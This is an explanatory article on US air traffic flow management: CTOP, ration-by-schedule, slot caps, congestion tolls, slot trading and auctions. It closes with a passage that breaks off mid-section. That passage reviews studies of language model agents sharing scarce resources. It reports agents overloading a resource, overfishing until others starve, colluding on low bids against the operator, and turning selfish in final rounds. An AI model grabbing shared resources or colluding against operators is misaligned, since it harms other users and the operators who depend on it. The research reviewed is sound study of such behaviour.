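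They tested the rules on four hours of real traffic heading for the Northeast on September 6, 2016, with 100 sets of random costs for the alternative routes. Airlines disclosed every route in some runs, and in others withheld a route whenever, according to the model, they would do better to keep the slot. After each allocation, airlines could swap and reroute their own flights. The table gives the average cost per flight, in minutes of ground delay or the equivalent.

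| Rule | All routes disclosed: as assigned | All routes disclosed: after airlines' changes | Some routes withheld: as assigned | Some routes withheld: after airlines' changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTOP | 27.4 | 23.4 | 44.1 | 22.5 |
| CTOP with compression | 25.8 | 22.8 | 25.8 | 22.8 |
| Compression, later flights keep main routes | 21.0 | 20.4 | 21.2 | 19.8 |
| Compression, airline's best combination | 21.0 | 19.5 | 21.4 | 19.7 |

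Withholding routes raised the cost of CTOP's initial assignments by 61 percent, but the airlines' own changes then brought it slightly below the cost with full disclosure. In this simulation, withholding routes therefore mainly harmed predictability, because the FAA issued assignments that airlines later changed. Adding compression nearly eliminated that problem but saved little delay. Counting the airline's other flights reduced the final cost by 12 to 17 percent compared with CTOP.

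Estes and Ball also simulated RBS without any assigned reroutes. After the airlines had rerouted flights themselves, the average cost was 25.1 minutes, which exceeded the cost under CTOP with full disclosure by less than two minutes. This may help explain why few airlines bothered with CTOP. However, the comparison somewhat understates CTOP's advantage, because the simulated airlines rearranged their flights perfectly, while real dispatchers have to rearrange them by hand during a storm.

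### Who gains from taking part

Low use of CTOP also perpetuated itself. Hodell, Brasil and colleagues (2020) report in *Demonstrating Early-Adopter Benefits of Submitting Multiple Trajectory Options for Airlines* that most airlines had no procedure for generating sets of routes. Airlines had little reason to invest in one because traffic managers rarely used CTOP. Some also feared that an airline taking part alone would have to give its slots to competitors.

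At a NASA workshop in 2018, staff from the FAA and three airlines examined these concerns using simulated arrivals at LaGuardia. The airport could take 36 flights an hour, but a storm limited its western approach to four. NASA's version of CTOP placed the constrained areas for all three approaches at the runway, so one program rationed both the approaches and the airport, and no flight was subject to two programs.

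| Airlines submitting routes | Total ground delay (hours) | Delta | American | JetBlue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118.5 | 48.3 | 33.6 | 0.5 |
| Only Delta | 52.9 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 1.1 |
| American, JetBlue, Southwest and United | 48.5 | 34.4 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| All | 44.6 | 23.7 | 10.7 | 1.7 |

Delta, the largest carrier at the airport, had the least delay when it alone submitted routes. Its participation also halved American's delay, because Delta's rerouted flights left more room on the western approach. JetBlue fared worse because its few flights, which came from the south and had no alternative routes, had to share their approach with flights avoiding the storm.

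These results should reassure an airline deciding whether to take part. They don't contradict Estes and Ball, because no airline in the simulation tried hiding a route to keep a slot.

In another run, the participants chose the reroutes themselves. They cut ground delay to 44 hours, about the same as CTOP with all airlines taking part, but added 6.8 hours of flying compared with CTOP's 5. If an hour in the air costs as much as two on the ground, their solution was only about 5 percent more expensive than CTOP's. They had already seen the results of the earlier runs, which probably helped.

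### CTOP in 2026

CTOP remains available. The FAA lists the 2014 circular as active, and *Traffic Management System*, part of the agency's instructions for staff, still includes the program. However, the FAA's guidance for pilots lists ground delay programs and airspace flow programs among the most common traffic measures, but not CTOP.

The FAA is replacing the software that runs all these programs. The FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)* describes the new system as equivalent in scope to the old one, so CTOP may well carry over. In June 2026 the agency awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026).

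The contract also covers an addition called SMART, which will coordinate schedules and routes before departure. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) says the agency planned to start using the new software in the fall. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* says the system uses AI to predict conflicts and help the agency and airlines agree on efficient routes and departure times. This is close to what CTOP was supposed to do. When it announced the contract, the FAA did not explain what an airline would get in return for accepting a longer route.

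### Negotiation between control centers

CTOP takes account of airlines' preferences but not those of the regional control centers that handle the flights. Sending traffic around Cleveland's airspace relieves Cleveland but may burden Washington. *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (Im, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) proposes that control centers negotiate over routes by trading credits, with each center trying to reduce its own congestion.

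Each center proposes a plan that assigns a route to every flight. The centers then take turns naming the plan they currently prefer. Each time a center names a plan, it promises the others a small payment if that plan wins, which makes the plan more expensive for that center and more attractive to the others.

Suppose plan X causes no congestion for center A and 10 units for center B, while plan Y causes 6 units for A and none for B. Both centers value a credit at one unit of congestion. Each time a center names a plan, it promises the other center one more credit if that plan is chosen. After A has named X three times and B has named Y three times, A is indifferent between the plans, because it would pay 3 credits under X, and under Y it would bear 6 units of congestion but receive 3 credits. The centers can therefore settle on Y, with B paying A 3 credits. If they keep naming the same plans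 without agreeing, the procedure reduces the payment added per turn until they agree or are nearly indifferent.

This procedure doesn't guarantee a good plan, because all the proposals may be poor. Im and colleagues therefore add a central authority that checks whether any center has promised more credits than it holds. If one has, the authority rejects the deal and tells all the centers to give that center's congestion more weight when they make new proposals. In round r, center i looks for the plan that minimizes

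(Jᵢ + w₁J₁ + … + wₙJₙ) / r

where J₁ to Jₙ are the congestion costs of the n centers, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to r − 1. As the rounds go on, a center's own congestion matters less compared with the shared part.

The authority controls this process through a tax-like parameter, κ. A center with R credits values each one at 1/(κR). A higher κ makes each credit worth less, so centers need more credits to compensate one another. They overspend more often, and the negotiation lasts longer. The "tax" raises no revenue, but it makes it harder for centers to use credits to win agreement to a plan before they have taken the others' congestion into account.

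Im and colleagues show that the centers reach an agreement they can afford within κB rounds (rounded up to a whole number), where B is the largest difference that the choice of plan can make to any one center's congestion. If B is 5 and κ is 2, the limit is ten rounds.

The efficiency guarantee is much weaker. The limit on excess congestion shrinks as the rounds go on and the weights become more equal, but the weights may stay unequal because centers with few credits run short more often. In the worst case, the limit for three centers is more than 4B, which guarantees nothing because no plan can be more than 3B worse than the best one.

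The results in the case study were better than this worst case. The Chicago, Indianapolis and Atlanta centers chose among five routes for each of 30 flights. Im and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with different values of κ and different credit holdings, but always with the same flights and routes. When credits were worth most, 98 percent of the negotiations ended after one round. When they were worth least, 90 percent ended with less total congestion than after the first round, and 79 percent ended with congestion spread more equally. At high values of κ, the results came close to those of a central optimizer and were better than those of voting or first come, first served.

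The simulated centers applied the authority's weights automatically. Im and colleagues don't show that a self-interested center would gain by applying them, and a center would need to know the other centers' congestion costs to do so. The real centers belong to the FAA, which could tell them which plan to use. Airlines are the ones with private information and competing interests, and the case study leaves out their costs, so it doesn't solve the problem of hidden routes.

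## Slot trading, auctions and congestion charges

Ration-by-schedule (RBS) shares out a shortage of landing slots but charges nobody for causing it. In the eight-flight example, where the airport can land one flight every two minutes, suppose American publishes a ninth flight, AAL4, due at 12:01 and ranked just behind AAL2. AAL4 gets the 12:04 slot, and the six flights behind it each land two minutes later. Total delay rises from 28 minutes to 43. American bears five of the extra 15 minutes and the other airlines bear ten.

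American also gets an additional slot, which is valuable even if AAL4 never flies. Suppose American cancels AAL4 once it has the slots. Compression then gives the 12:04 slot to a later flight and moves AAL3 up to 12:08. AAL3 lands six minutes earlier than if American had never published AAL4, while UAL2, COA1 and USA2 each land two minutes later. The reward for reporting the cancellation therefore also gives American a reason to schedule the flight.

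An airline is unlikely to do this on purpose with a single flight, because it publishes its timetable weeks before anyone can forecast fog and sells tickets for every flight on it. But the general incentive exists. Ball, Donohue and Hoffman (2003) argue in *Auctions for the Safe, Efficient and Equitable Allocation of Airspace System Resources* that US policy in effect encourages airlines to overbook airports and then cancel or delay flights.

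### Why airlines overschedule

They give two reasons why an airline gains little by scheduling fewer flights. A competitor can add the flights it leaves out and take some of its market share. And if the government later cuts flights at the airport, the airline with the most flights will probably get the largest share of what remains, so the loss may be permanent. Both reasons applied at O'Hare in 2026. According to the Federal Register, United published the largest increase in flights there while saying publicly that it didn't want American to grow at its expense.

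Airlines quickly add flights when a limit is loosened or removed. The FAA had restricted flights at LaGuardia since the late 1960s, but in 2000 a new law exempted many flights from the limit. *A Solution to Airport Delays* (Whalen, Carlton and colleagues, 2008) reports that scheduled arrivals rose by 34 percent and the share that landed on time fell from 75 to 47 percent. It also reports that arrivals rose by 37 percent at O'Hare and 58 percent at New York's Kennedy airport after the limits there ended. The O'Hare figure probably overstates the effect, because it starts from February 2002, when airlines had cut back after the September 11 attacks.

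Airlines usually pay a landing fee that depends on the aircraft's weight and is the same at all hours. An airline therefore pays less to land a regional jet with 50 seats than a jet with 180 seats, though both use the runway for the same few minutes. At LaGuardia, the average aircraft had 143 seats in early 1998 and 94 in early 2007. More frequent flights with smaller aircraft give passengers more choice of departure times, but each flight needs its own slot.

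### Caps and use-it-or-lose-it rules

Ball (2015) writes in *Collaborative Decision Making* that virtually all European airports control slots and generally keep schedules within what they can handle in bad weather. Very few US airports control slots, and schedules at the busier ones approach or exceed what they can handle in good weather. The US system makes better use of its capacity, but its delays are more variable and sometimes extreme. In 2003, Ball and colleagues put LaGuardia's maximum safe rate at 40 arrivals an hour in good weather and 32 in bad. A cap of 32 would leave eight landings unused in every hour of good weather, while a cap of 40 would require a ground delay program whenever the weather was bad.

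The FAA limits flights at a few airports. *Operating Limitations at New York LaGuardia Airport* (Federal Register, 2026) caps LaGuardia at 71 scheduled takeoffs and landings an hour, plus three unscheduled ones, until October 28, 2028. The FAA issued the order as a temporary measure in 2006 and has extended it ten times. Kennedy's limit is 81 scheduled takeoffs and landings an hour (Federal Register, 2026). Washington's Reagan National also has slot controls.

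The FAA allocated LaGuardia's slots free of charge to the airlines that held the equivalent rights at the start of 2007. When it lowered the limit from 75 to 71 slots an hour in 2009, it let airlines keep the slots they had and only stopped reassigning those they gave up or lost. Seventeen years later, most controlled hours still have between 72 and 75 slots, so airlines have evidently given up or lost very few.

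To stop airlines from hoarding slots, the FAA withdraws a slot if its holder uses it less than 80 percent of the time over two months. It may then reassign the slot by lottery. But this rule also penalizes an airline for leaving capacity free. The Points Guy gives the example of an airline that runs 16 flights a day between New York and Washington when there is demand for only ten. The six extra flights add to congestion, but they protect slots the airline expects to want later.

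In 2023 the FAA relaxed the rule because it was short of air traffic controllers. An airline could return up to 10 percent of its New York slots for the summer without losing them permanently. With their claims to the slots protected, Delta and United said they would try to return the full 10 percent and use larger aircraft on some of the remaining flights.

View from the Wing's *FAA Lets Airlines Keep New York Airport Slots Without Flying* reports that the FAA has since extended this waiver several times, most recently through October 30, 2027. An airline with 100 slots can now return ten, use each of the other 90 only 80 percent of the time, and keep all 100 while operating 72 percent of them. View from the Wing objects that this blocks competition, which is fair, since the airline keeps its claim and newcomers can't have the slots. But the waiver is meant to reduce the number of flights,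 and giving the slots to other airlines would defeat that purpose.

At O'Hare, the FAA normally reviews schedules and seeks voluntary changes, but doesn't allocate slots or require a minimum level of use. In March 2026 it held two rounds of meetings with the airlines and then imposed its cap by order. An amendment by the FAA (2026) postponed the start from May 17 to June 2 because airlines had already assigned crews for the summer. The cap did not prevent significant delays, which Shepardson attributes to runway construction and weather. United has warned that limits at O'Hare could last until 2034, according to CBS News' *Chicago O'Hare Airport breaks summer passenger record* (2026).

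### A toll on the delay that others bear

A cap limits the number of flights, but an airline that holds slots for free still pays nothing for the congestion it causes. A congestion toll for roads charges each driver the full external cost. Brueckner (2009), in *Airport Congestion Management*, explains why airports need a different formula. One driver is a tiny part of the traffic, but an airline may operate half the flights at an airport. When it adds a flight, it delays its own other flights too, and it has a reason to take that into account. The toll should therefore cover only the remaining delay:

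toll = marginal congestion damage × (1 − the airline's share of flights)

Marginal congestion damage is the total cost of the delay that one more flight causes, including the value of passengers' time. It is high at busy hours and can be zero at quiet ones.

In *The Economics of Airport Congestion*, Brueckner derives this from a model with two airlines. Here is a simple version with invented numbers. Suppose a flight in a busy hour is worth $6,000 before congestion costs, and each flight in that hour adds $100 to the congestion cost of every flight. With F flights, each is worth 6,000 − 100F dollars after congestion costs, and one more flight would add 100F dollars to the others' costs. An airline with f of the flights bears only 100f dollars of that increase, so it keeps adding flights until 6,000 − 100F = 100f.

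| Airlines | Toll per flight | Flights per hour | Net benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tiny ones | None | 60 | $0 |
| Two equal ones | None | 40 | $80,000 |
| Two equal ones | $1,500 | 30 | $90,000 |
| Two equal ones | $3,000 | 20 | $80,000 |
| One | None | 30 | $90,000 |

The net benefit, which includes the toll revenue because somebody receives it, is highest with 30 flights. A single airline chooses that number without a toll because it bears all the damage itself. Without a toll, two equal airlines together operate ten flights too many. At 30 flights, one more flight does $3,000 of damage, half of it to the other airline, so the right toll is $1,500 per flight. A road-style toll of the full $3,000 would also charge each airline for damage that it already takes into account, and together they would operate ten flights too few.

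The model assumes that an airline can't raise fares by flying less. An airline that can do so already has a reason to limit its flights, so the toll should be lower. Brueckner notes that the best toll could even be negative, meaning the airport would pay airlines to fly more. He would rather subsidize routes with too little competition and charge a separate toll at the airport.

### The large carrier's discount

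Under the formula, an airport's largest carrier pays the least per flight. In 2009 Delta operated more than 70 percent of Atlanta's flights and AirTran around 10 percent. If one more flight imposed $3,000 in costs, Delta would pay about $900 per flight and AirTran $2,700. Delta would still pay more in total. In an hour with 100 flights, it would pay $63,000 for its 70 flights, and AirTran would pay $27,000 for its 10.

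Brueckner expects small carriers to oppose such a toll fiercely, whatever the economic logic. Charging every carrier the same toll instead would work reasonably well where the main carriers are of similar size, as in Boston, but at a hub it would lead the dominant carrier to cut too many flights and small carriers to cut too few. Another weakness of the share-based formula is that an airline could lower its toll per flight by adding flights if the airport recalculated shares every season.

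Economists also disagree about whether airlines take into account the delays they cause themselves. If a dominant airline spreads out its flights to avoid delaying itself, its airport should have shorter delays than airports with the same number of flights but no dominant airline. Brueckner found this in a small sample in 2002, and Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai found it in data on individual flights in 2003.

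Joseph Daniel and Katherine Harback instead compared hourly traffic at hub airports with a simulation of an airline that considers the delays its flights cause one another. Such an airline should spread out its arrivals and departures, but the real hub airlines bunched them much more tightly. Daniel and Harback attribute this to the small carriers at each hub. If the hub airline moves a flight out of the busy hour, a small carrier moves one in, so the hub airline gains nothing. On this account, every airline should pay for all the delay it causes, with no discount for the large carrier.

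The FAA saw this kind of gap-filling at O'Hare after it persuaded United and American to cut flights, according to the article in Resources. That supports Daniel and Harback's explanation, at least where small carriers are free to add flights. The hub evidence is harder to interpret because a hub airline may bunch its flights so that passengers can connect, and accept the resulting delay.

In their 2003 chapter, Ball and colleagues also doubt that dominant airlines limit their own flights to reduce delays, citing Atlanta, which was among the most concentrated airports and had many delays. But their own figures for 18 airports mostly show fewer long delays where concentration was higher. The six most concentrated airports averaged about 13 long delays per thousand flights, and the five least concentrated averaged 47. LaGuardia accounts for much of the difference, but without it the least concentrated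 group still averages about 20. The comparison is rough because it ignores differences in weather and in how close each airport was to its capacity.

The dispute affects the size of the toll more than the case for having one. Assuming that small carriers fill any gap, Daniel calculated that a toll at Minneapolis–St. Paul would average about $1,000 a flight in 2007 dollars, falling to about $360 once airlines had moved flights to quieter hours. In his model, the toll relieved congestion as much as a 30 percent increase in the airport's capacity would.

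### One price under a fixed cap

Tradable slots avoid the need to settle this question. Suppose the airport in the numerical example issues 30 slots and lets the two airlines trade them. Total traffic is now fixed, so when one airline buys a slot, the other operates one flight fewer and congestion stays the same. Neither airline needs to consider its effect on congestion. Each flight is worth $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000, so that is the price of a slot.

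That price equals the full congestion damage, yet it doesn't reduce traffic to 20 flights as a $3,000 toll would. An airline that drops a flight under the toll also relieves congestion for its remaining flights, but under the cap another airline uses the slot and congestion stays the same. Large and small carriers can therefore pay the same price, and the slots go to the most valuable flights. An auction leads to the same allocation in theory, but the money goes to the airport.

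The airport still has to choose the right number of slots. Brueckner warns that allowing too few would keep out travelers who need to fly at busy times. Daniel thinks half-hour slots are too crude, because spreading a hub's departures over just ten more minutes can greatly reduce congestion. He thinks a toll that changes every minute would spread them out better.

Airlines have traded slots at the capped US airports less actively than the theory assumes. Slot sales became legal in 1985, but after an initial burst of sales the FAA found that airlines rarely offered more than a few slots at a time. Whalen and colleagues suggest several reasons. The FAA can take a slot back at any time, so buying one is risky. It has also given slots away to newcomers, including 75 to JetBlue at Kennedy, and an airline that hopes for free slots will offer less for existing ones. The FAA suspected that the market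 was failing, but Hideki Fukui's study of trades in the late 1990s found no clear evidence of anticompetitive behavior.

### Two-for-two trades

Airlines could also trade slots during a ground delay program, when they know which flights are urgent. Compression exchanges one unusable slot for one usable slot. Vossen and colleagues extend the idea to pairs of usable slots. Their example has two airlines, each with an important flight and a less important one:

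| Swap | Effect on airline A | Effect on airline B |
|---|---|---|
| A's important flight with B's less important one | +$500 | −$300 |
| A's less important flight with B's important one | −$200 | +$700 |
| Both | +$300 | +$400 |

B would refuse the first swap if it were offered alone, and A would refuse the second. Together, the two swaps leave A $300 better off and B $400 better off. Neither airline has to cancel a flight or pay the other.

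*Slot Trading Opportunities in Collaborative Ground Delay Programs* (Vossen and Ball, 2006) describes a system in which airlines make "at-least, at-most" offers. An airline offers to delay one flight to no later than a stated time if another of its flights moves to a stated earlier time or better. The FAA would match the offers, as it does in compression.

Vossen and colleagues simulated slot trading for 15 ground delay programs at Boston between January and April 2001. The simulated airlines offered every pair of moves that would improve their on-time performance, and the researchers compared the results with the best schedule a central planner could have found. In other simulations, airlines tried to reduce the cost of passengers' delays. The researchers concluded that trading had potential but that the gains depended heavily on which offers airlines made. Carriers with small aircraft could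 also limit the gains.

Barter can be hard for airlines with small aircraft because each airline must gain from the trade. Suppose a jet with 180 passengers is due to land 20 minutes after another airline's jet with 50, and a minute of delay costs each passenger 50 cents. If the two jets swap slots, the passengers on the large jet gain $1,800 and those on the small one lose $500. But if the other airline flies only 50-seat jets, it may have no other flight that would gain enough to make up for the loss.

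### Side payments

A side payment would solve this. If the large carrier paid the small one $1,000, the large carrier would be $800 better off and the small one $500. Any payment between $500 and $1,800 would leave both better off. Vossen and colleagues suggest such payments as a way to persuade small carriers to accept delays.

However, payments don't make airlines honest. The small carrier can exaggerate in the hope of a higher price, claiming that a delay costs it $1,500, and the trade will fall through if the large carrier claims to gain only $1,200. Baek and Balakrishnan's *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Reallocation Mechanisms for Airport Landing Slots* cites an earlier proof that no exchange can always be efficient, get truthful claims from participants, cover its own costs and leave nobody worse off.

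They leave payments to later work and examine two ways of exchanging slots without money. In the first, airlines report what a delay would cost each flight, and the mediator scales the reports so that every airline has the same average cost. It then finds the schedule with the lowest total scaled cost among those that leave no airline worse off by its own report.

The scaling stops an airline from gaining by exaggerating all its costs, but the airline can still gain by exaggerating the differences between them. In one example, delay costs an airline 1.1 per slot for one flight and 0.9 for another. If the airline reports these costs, the first flight moves up one slot and the second moves back one, for a gain of 0.2. If it reports 1.3 and 0.7, which have the same average, each flight moves two slots and the airline gains 0.4.

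The second mechanism is two-for-two trading. The mediator accepts as many compatible offers as possible without knowing what any of them is worth. Suppose an airline has two offers involving the same flight, one worth 90 and the other worth 1. If it submits both, the mediator may accept the one worth 1, but if it submits only the better offer, it may get no trade. The best choice depends on what the other airlines offer.

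Baek and Balakrishnan simulated both mechanisms for 62 programs at San Francisco and 36 at LaGuardia in the summer of 2016, estimating delay costs mainly from aircraft size. The average San Francisco program delayed 60 flights by half an hour each, or 30 hours in total. With honest reports, the first mechanism saved the cost of a little over four hours of delay to an average flight, and two-for-two trading saved the cost of less than two hours.

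In the two-for-two simulations, an airline did well by submitting only its most valuable offers. At San Francisco, an airline that held back about 80 percent of its useful offers got 72 percent of the savings it could have made by knowing every competitor's offers. Total savings were higher when all airlines chose how selective to be than when they submitted every useful offer, but savings were much lower when all of them were very selective. Some selfish behavior therefore helped here, though many of the simulations hadn't reached a stable outcome when the researchers stopped them.

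None of these exchanges would make an airline pay for overscheduling. They begin with the slots RBS assigns, so an airline that publishes more flights has more to trade. Side payments would strengthen the incentive to overschedule, because American could publish AAL4 for nothing and sell its slot on a foggy day. This matters less at an airport with a cap, where an airline can't create a slot by publishing another flight.

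### The plan to auction New York's slots

In an auction, airlines would pay for their slots from the start. Whalen and colleagues propose that the FAA decide how many flights an airport can handle in each period and sell the slots to the highest bidders, unless a purchase would give an airline too much market power. They prefer this to a toll because the FAA knows more about runway capacity than about setting prices. Corporate jet operators would also have to bid. Perhaps 10 or 20 percent of the slots would expire each year and return to auction, which would give newcomers a regular chance to bid.

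In 2003, Ball and colleagues proposed three markets for slots. Airlines would buy long-term leases at auction, trade them with each other as their plans changed, and exchange slots on the day of the flight. Donohue and Hoffman, in *Reducing Airport Delays*, expect either auctions or peak charges to discourage low-value flights at busy hours and encourage airlines to use larger aircraft.

In 2008 the FAA tried a cautious version of this, a plan to take back a small percentage of each airline's slots at the New York airports every year and auction them. The agency published its rule for LaGuardia on October 10, to take effect on December 9. The airlines went to court, the federal appeals court in Washington stayed the rule, and the FAA later rescinded it. In the autumn of 2009, Brueckner described the auction plan as withdrawn.

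The airlines' main objection was that they would have to pay for slots they already held for free. Whalen and colleagues point out that a slot is legally a permit to operate, not the airline's property. That answers the legal objection but not the financial one, because airlines had built their schedules around these slots. Brueckner argues that free slots should end up with the same airlines as auctioned ones if they can be traded, so the FAA could let airlines keep them and focus on making trading work. He suggests a central website that hides the identities of buyers and sellers, presumably so that an airline can't refuse to sell to a competitor.

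This would satisfy the incumbents, but it would also give them the value of the slots. A newcomer would have to buy slots from the airlines it wants to compete with. An incumbent that flew a half-empty regional jet at 5 p.m. would still give up the money it could have made by selling or leasing the slot.

Airlines also oppose congestion tolls. The article in Resources argues that tolls could replace weight-based landing fees and fall to zero at quiet hours, so airlines' total costs need not rise by much. Passengers would probably pay more at busy times, which would move some of them to other flights.

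The airlines had a stronger case when they argued that the FAA's hourly slot limits for New York were too strict, which Brueckner treats as an open question. An auction can show which airline values a slot most, but the FAA still has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

Some critics of auctions would rather build runways. Whalen and colleagues accept that airports may need to expand, but new runways cost billions and take many years to build. They add that without a price for existing capacity, governments may build runways that aren't worth their cost.

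The 2006 order for LaGuardia was supposed to last only until the FAA wrote a permanent rule. When the agency extended the order again in June 2026, it said it was still considering one.

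## Whether language model agents restrain themselves

Slot rules, tolls and caps would matter less if users held back on their own when a resource was busy. Airlines at O'Hare didn't, but AI agents might, because a developer can train the same disposition into every copy of a model. Researchers have tested for this restraint in small games where language model agents draw on a shared resource. The results vary widely with the prompt, the model and what the agents can see.

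### Requests for a fixed capacity

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents decide each round whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. The agents couldn't communicate. They knew the capacity and the number of players, and typically saw how many agents had requested a unit in each of the last five to ten rounds. An agent scored a point if it made a request and total requests stayed within capacity, or if it made no request and the total exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point. Mori and Johnson instructed each agent to score as much as possible over 30 to 100 rounds.

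With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds. The smaller ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8 percent. If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to make a request, they would have overloaded the resource in 31.25 percent of rounds on average, because three or more agents make requests in 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes.

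Coin tossing is a strange standard for agents that want points, though. If the other three toss coins, an agent wins half the time by making a request and one time in eight by staying out, so it should always make one. If all four make requests at the same rate, that rate must be about 65 percent for none to gain by changing its own, and the resource then overloads in about 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models therefore showed no restraint and acted roughly as self-interested players would, but their instructions gave them no reason to do otherwise.

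The 72.5 percent overload rate for the larger models is doubtful. An overload in a four-player game takes at least three requests, so at that rate the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. But Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 large-model agents from these games in a behavioural group that contributed in only 21 percent of rounds on average. These numbers are very hard to reconcile. The runs also differed in the personalities given to the agents and in how much randomness was added to their choices, so they are weak evidence that more capable models overload a resource more.

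Giving agents a personality in a sentence or two greatly changed how often they overloaded the resource. In games with three large-model agents and a capacity of one, agents described as cautious and inclined to stay home when in doubt overloaded it in 25 percent of rounds, about the same as agents that each make requests at random one time in three. Contrarians overloaded it in 70 percent of rounds, agents told that patterns repeat in 81 percent, and optimists in 89 percent. However, across all the runs, more than half of the cautious agents belonged to a group that rarely made requests and whose longest spell without the resource averaged 73.5 rounds.

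Mori and Johnson suspect that similar models reason alike and so make requests at the same moments. If N agents each make a request with probability p, and any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If 50 agents each toss a coin independently to decide whether to make a request, the standard deviation of the total is 3.5 requests. A correlation of 0.1 between their choices raises it to 8.6. Correlation is a serious concern for large populations, but it doesn't explain why the optimists overloaded the resource. The optimists' choices were almost uncorrelated by Mori and Johnson's measure, and the overload occurred because each of them made a request in most rounds.

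Agents that show the right amount of restraint on average still need an allocation rule. Four coin-tossing agents request two units on average, but they overload the resource in 31 percent of rounds and leave some of it idle in another 31 percent. A rota that served two agents in each round would prevent both problems.

### Bids for a divisible resource

Under the proportional-share rule, or Kelly mechanism, each user submits a bid, pays it, and receives a share of the resource equal to its share of all bids. If A bids 3 and B bids 1, A gets three-quarters. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested the rule with agents running on Google's Gemini Pro. In the paper's two-agent example, the whole resource is worth 2 to either agent.

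| A's bid | B's bid | A's share | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 78% | 1.21 | 0.34 |

The first row shows the selfish outcome, in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own bid. Both do better in the second row, but each could then gain by raising its bid, as A does in the third.

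Agents prompted to consider only the current round settled on the selfish outcome. Agents prompted to maximize their gain over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on where they started. With a third prompt, agents were told that if everyone cut their bids by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and everyone would pay less. They were advised to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. Two agents that played ten rounds with this prompt came close to the cooperative outcome. At one point, one bid 0.1 and the other 0.2. The lower bidder's gain was 0.57, still more than 0.50, so it kept its bid at 0.1 and waited for the other to follow.

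This cooperation was hardly spontaneous, since the prompt described the strategy. The two agents still consumed the whole resource and only paid the operator less for it. An operator that relied on bids to make users pay for congestion would probably call this collusion. Lower bids also do not move the resource to whoever values it most. If it is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, the selfish bids are 4/9 and 2/9, and A gets two-thirds, although the total value would be highest if A got everything. Halving both bids leaves that split unchanged.

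Yao and colleagues also ran a game that comes closer to real restraint. Each agent chooses a quantity, and every unit is worth less as the total grows, much as each flight lost value to congestion in the two-airline example. Selfish agents would choose 5 units each, but 3.75 each gives them the highest joint gain. In a run with two agents, both started at 5. One cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75. Each had cut its quantity by a quarter, the same proportion by which the best toll reduced the two airlines' flights.

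The restraint faded towards the end. With two rounds left, one agent raised its quantity to 4.5, and in the last round it acted purely selfishly. An agent that a user starts for a single task on a computing cluster is always close to its last round, even though the cluster keeps running.

### Fisheries and energy reserves

The best-known test of this kind is GovSim, a 2024 simulation. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a game in which agents play fishermen who decide how much to catch and then talk. The game lasts up to 12 months and ends early if the fish run out. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models sustained the resource in the original experiments, mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term effects of their catches.

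Newer models do better, but unevenly. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a modified version with five agents and 12 rounds. The lake holds 100 tons of fish. After each round's catch, the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit, so the agents can take 50 tons a round indefinitely. Each agent needs seven tons a round, or 35 for all five, and one that falls short starves unless it has savings. The agents could talk in every run, and in some runs they could also write binding rules, such as catch limits, and vote on them. Each model played five runs with rule-making and five without.

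| Model | Runs in which nobody starved, talk only | Rounds with overfishing, talk only | Runs in which nobody starved, with own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 100% | 4 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 21% | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 of 5 | 10% | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 0% | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 of 5 | 5% | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 5 |
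| Mistral Small 4 | 3 of 5 | 23% | 1 of 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0 of 5 |

When they could only talk, the GPT-5.4 Mini agents evidently took seven tons each, round after round. The Haiku agents overfished from the start, and their games lasted 2.6 rounds on average. The Mistral Large 3 agents never overfished, but typically fewer than two of the five survived, although the lake could have fed them all. Restraint can therefore fail because agents take too little or because the wrong agents hold back. Larger models did not consistently do better, since the larger Claude did better than the smaller one but the larger Mistral did worse.

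The agents' success rate rose from 52.5 to 75 percent when they made their own rules, although the difference is not statistically significant once Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons. Making rules didn't help when fish were scarce. In a version where the lake shrank until it could barely support five agents over the whole game, 5 percent of runs avoided starvation with or without rules. When the lake shrank further, 2.5 percent of runs avoided starvation with rules and none did without them. The agents often proposed removing some members so that the rest could live, but almost always voted these proposals down. Ration-by-schedule avoids such votes because the airlines agreed on the order before anyone knew whose flights the fog would delay.

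Scarcity was also the deciding factor in an electricity experiment reported in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Four agents each managed an electricity user with its own battery and a connection to a shared reserve. Each agent's instructions were to keep its own supply going. They included a note that drawing the reserve down heavily could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but no request to cooperate or protect the reserve. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's withdrawals. Three models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, were each tested in ten runs of 24 rounds per condition.

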